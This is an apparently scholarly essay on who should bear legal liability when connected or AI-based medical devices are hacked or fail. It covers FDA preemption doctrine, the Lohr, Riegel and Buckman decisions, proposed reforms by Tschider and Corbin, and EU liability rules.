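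Tschider makes her fullest argument in the 2021 article, which covers injuries from faulty AI as well as from attacks. Under a bargain Congress struck in 1976, the FDA would check that devices were safe, and manufacturers would answer to one set of federal requirements instead of a different set in each state. According to Tschider, people expected at the time that the agency could regulate the industry completely. Patients lost much of their right to sue, supposedly because a thorough review had already protected them. Tschider thinks AI undermines this bargain, because the review doesn't provide that protection if reviewers cannot foresee what an opaque, changing model will do.

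Tschider wants courts to consider three things before they apply preemption, the rule that blocks these lawsuits: how the FDA structured its review, how the device was designed, and what kind of technology it uses. If the agency reviewed a surgical robot's arm and its software separately, for example, a court might find that nobody had examined the combination that injured the patient. She does not ask for an end to preemption itself.

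Tschider's fairly modest aim is for more claims to survive long enough for patients' lawyers to obtain evidence of how the design failed. She leaves open whether the patients would win. She also limits herself to claims about design, because appeals courts have tended to dismiss claims about warnings and labels.

Tschider defends a duty that would require manufacturers to make their designs reasonably safe. The FDA would enforce it before an injury, and patients would enforce it in court afterwards. "Reasonably" is hard to define, and Tschider returned to it in a 2023 article, "Locking Down 'Reasonable' Cybersecurity Duty".

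### Why the manufacturer?

Corbin argues that developers should bear more of the risk because they are in the best position to find and reduce it. But hospitals also have some control. The FDA's 2016 guidance calls security a "shared responsibility" of manufacturers, users, network specialists and software suppliers. The textbook chapter *Medical Device Product Security* points out that when Microsoft patches a flaw in Windows, a scanner that runs Windows stays vulnerable until someone installs the patch. It makes sense to divide the duty according to control, so that the manufacturer has to supply a tested patch and the hospital has to install it. The hospital has very little control over an implant such as a pacemaker. It cannot rewrite the code, and the patient cannot inspect it, so nearly all of the duty falls on the manufacturer.

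Corbin argues that manufacturers would not do enough about security without being forced. The main evidence is a 2017 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Of the manufacturers surveyed, 67% thought an attack on one of their devices was likely, but only 17% had taken substantial steps to prevent one. Only 9% tested their devices every year once they were in use. Respondents said their companies would raise the security budget only after a potentially life-threatening attack. Part of Corbin's explanation is that buyers find it very hard to compare the security of two products, so a company that spends more on security may gain nothing.

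According to Corbin, 31% of surveyed developers knew of real attacks involving connected devices, whereas the FDA knows of nobody who has purposely targeted a device in clinical use. The respondents may have been counting ransomware and other indirect incidents. The survey predates section 524B, so it is poor evidence of what manufacturers do now. But it suggests that many companies recognized the danger and did little about it while security was voluntary.

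Manufacturers object that binding duties would drive developers out of the field and hold back useful devices. Delay can hurt people. For example, a diabetic who waits another year for an automated pump may have dangerous blood sugar lows in the meantime. Corbin doubts that many companies would leave, since manufacturers in almost every other industry are already liable for flaws in their products.

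Buyers may also be willing to cover some of the cost. Speakers on a panel reported by RAPS said that hospitals will pay extra for devices with better protection. The panel was not entirely neutral, since its moderator was the head of MedSec, the security firm that found the St. Jude flaws. If the speakers are right, hospitals' suppliers already have some market incentive to improve, and the case for requiring better security is stronger for implants, because patients rarely choose a model for its encryption.

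Corbin thinks the law should recognize that when a criminal hijacks a company's pump, the company is also a victim. She cites an estimate that programmers make 10 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, they would make 1,000 to 5,000 errors in a device with 100,000 lines, and no amount of testing would be sure to find them all. It would therefore be unfair to make the company pay for every successful attack.

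Making a careless company pay can still be fair. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord responsible for an attack on a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline, and the tenant could not secure the hallway herself. A manufacturer that knows about a flaw in a pacemaker is in much the same position as the landlord.

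Updates complicate the duty to fix flaws. *The Internet of Things + Medical Devices = Liability (Part 1)* (2018), a post by the law firm Seyfarth, warns manufacturers that they may be liable for failing to update devices as flaws become known. But an update can disable a pacemaker, as a few of St. Jude's updates did. If courts made a manufacturer pay for every failed update and every missed one, it would be liable whatever it did. A more workable duty would be to develop and test a fix promptly, explain the risks of installing it and of not installing it, and leave the decision to the patient and doctor.

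Tully, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Connected medical technology and cybersecurity informed consent*, propose telling patients about the security risks before they agree to use a device. This is useful when there is a real alternative, such as a pump without a wireless link. But someone who may die without a pacemaker will accept almost any risk of hacking, so informed consent cannot replace secure design.

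### What other scholars would do

Corbin agrees with Tschider that the threat of lawsuits can make devices safer, but she thinks existing law handles hacked devices poorly. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took every precaution. But some states may not count software as a product, and a court may decide that the hacker, not the manufacturer, caused the injury. In a negligence claim over design, the patient must show that a safer design was available, which is hard because all software has flaws. A patient who argues more generally that the company was careless needs a standard to measure it against, and federal law had set no binding one when Corbin wrote. A warranty claim is likely to fail because user agreements, which only 8% of consumers read, disclaim responsibility for insecure software.

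Corbin proposes that legislators forbid manufacturers of connected medical devices from disclaiming liability for insecure code and create a "safe harbor", a legal defense for companies that follow a recognized security framework. She insists on making both changes together, because a company that can escape liability through its user agreement has little reason to qualify for the defense. Ohio passed a safe harbor in 2018 for businesses facing lawsuits over data breaches. New York also considered a broad one but left it out of the final law.

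The safe harbor is the weaker half of the plan. Ohio's law concerns stolen data, and a company with a good security program can still sell a dangerous pump. The company might follow every recommendation in the framework and still leave a flaw unfixed for a year. Legislators could close this gap by denying the defense to any company that knew of a serious flaw and did not act in time.

Corbin assumes in a footnote that preemption does not block the patient's claim, whereas Tschider makes preemption her main subject. Their proposals work best together, because banning disclaimers would do little for a pacemaker patient whose claim federal law already blocks, and a patient who overcame preemption would still face the problems Corbin describes.

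Lawsuits also come too late for the first victim because, as Gaul (2018) points out in *Hacking Your Heart*, someone has to suffer harm before a patient or hospital can sue. She suggests turning the FDA's recommendations into requirements, as Congress partly did in 2022. Matwyshyn, in *The Internet of Bodies*, predicts that physical injuries will change the law because courts and legislators will consider them worthy of compensation. In the past, insecure software mostly cost people money, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses from a defective product. A patient overdosed by a hijacked pump would not face that obstacle, but no confirmed case has yet tested Matwyshyn's prediction.

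Farringer (2019), in *Maybe If We Turn It Off and Then Turn It Back On Again?*, looks for the cause in the American health system, which includes both large hospital groups and single-doctor practices that can rarely afford a security specialist. Anti-fraud laws have made it harder for hospitals to help these practices. The laws forbid hospitals to reward doctors for referrals, and giving a nearby practice free security software could look like such a reward. Farringer wants organizations to share resources and connect their systems more easily. She acknowledges that combining data creates a bigger target, but expects the benefits to outweigh the risk if the technology has suitable protections. In October 2019 the government proposed letting hospitals donate security tools, and it adopted the change in 2020.

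Like Tschider, Farringer doubts that adjusting the existing rules will be enough. But her remedy would mostly strengthen hospitals and clinics, while Tschider's puts pressure on manufacturers. Farringer's approach is better suited to ransomware, which accounts for most of the documented harm, but it would do little about a flaw inside an implant.

Shackelford, Mattioli and colleagues (2018) argue that discussions of device security often miss problems in the long supply chains that provide a manufacturer's components, and they look for gaps in the FDA's rules. This fits Tschider's view of a device as one part of a larger system, but long supply chains make responsibility harder to assign. Corbin notes that nobody has clearly divided liability among the many coders, suppliers and sellers. The simplest rule for the patient would be to hold the company that sells the finished device responsible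 and let it recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault.

Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen examine the European rules in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*. They worry that security flaws will make people hesitant to use AI devices, and Tschider likewise warns that patients and doctors may forgo new technology they do not trust. The main difference is in the law. Since 2021 the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to take information security into account when developing software. They must also specify what protection the surrounding network needs, so that hospitals know their share of the work. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to protect high-risk systems against poisoned data and manipulated inputs, but it does not apply yet.

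European manufacturers also have no equivalent of the American protection against injury claims. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device can count as defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect. Patients do not have to prove that their own device is faulty, and the manufacturer may have to pay for the operation to replace it. The reasoning could extend to security flaws, because every device that runs the same software has the same flaw.

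A new EU directive goes further for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Software will count as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable if it fails to supply a security update needed to keep a device safe. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the hacker. European patients will have much of what Tschider and Corbin want for Americans.

### Three Supreme Court cases

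An American patient's chances in court depend heavily on three cases about preemption. The first began in 1990, when Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker, which had come to market through the 510(k) route, failed and she needed emergency surgery. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her claims to proceed. It also said that states may award damages in what lawyers call a parallel claim, where a company breaks a state duty that matches a federal one.

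In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws sued a consultant whom they accused of lying to the FDA to get the screws cleared. The Supreme Court ruled against them because it is the FDA's job to punish fraud against the agency.

Charles Riegel was hurt when a balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court rejected his claims by eight votes to one. The Court reasoned that a jury that found the design unreasonable would in effect require a different design from the one the FDA had approved. The Court left room for parallel claims, but *Buckman* limits these too. The patient has to show that the company broke both a federal requirement and a duty that state law would recognize on its own.

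In the introduction, Tschider groups *Lohr* with *Riegel* as decisions that strengthened preemption. This obscures the plaintiff's win in *Lohr*, which matters greatly to a patient whose device has an unpatched flaw.

### A known flaw and a missing patch

Imagine a company that learns in January that a stranger with a radio can drain the battery of one of its pacemakers. Its engineers finish a patch in March, but managers delay the release to avoid bad publicity. In October someone drains a patient's battery, and he collapses and suffers brain damage. The pacemaker had premarket approval. Another company behaves in the same way over an infusion pump with 510(k) clearance, and a stranger gives a patient an overdose. The two patients could make the same four allegations:

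| Allegation | Pacemaker with premarket approval | Pump with 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| The design should have rejected the stranger's commands | Preempted under *Riegel* | Usually not preempted, under *Lohr* |
| The company should have released the patch | Preempted unless federal law also required it | Usually not preempted |
| The company lied to the FDA about the flaw | Preempted under *Buckman* | Preempted under *Buckman* |
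| The company failed to report the flaw to the FDA | Courts disagree | Courts disagree |

In 2018 the pacemaker patient would probably have lost. The FDA only recommended prompt patches, so a state duty to release one would have added to the federal requirements. He could have argued that the company broke the FDA's binding quality rules, but courts disagree about whether such general rules can support a parallel claim. The lack of binding security rules gave the company less reason to fix the flaw and left him without a federal duty to cite in court.

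His claim is stronger if the company applied for approval after section 524B took effect, because federal law now requires patches for dangerous flaws. He would still need a matching duty under state law. Many states require a company to warn people about a danger it discovers after a sale, but far fewer require it to repair the product. A claim based on the company's failure to report is no safer. In 2013 a federal appeals court allowed such a claim under Arizona law, in a case about a Medtronic pain pump. Five years later the Arizona Supreme Court held that state law imposed no duty to report.

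The pacemaker patient might have a stronger case if his device used a model that kept learning. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, preemption presumes a fixed design. If the model has changed since the FDA approved it, he can argue that the agency never approved the version that injured him. Tschider wants courts to consider this argument, among others. The company may answer that the FDA approved in advance its plan for changing the model, and that every version released under the plan should have the same protection.

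The pump patient can usually bring her design claim, and the finished patch helps her because it is good evidence that a safer design was possible. The company will also find it harder to blame only the attacker, because it knew how an attack could happen. But she still has to prove that an attack occurred, and if the pump keeps no reliable record of the commands it receives, she may be unable to rule out a malfunction or her own mistake. A duty to keep such a record, and to make it hard for an intruder to erase, would help her more than most of the other reforms.
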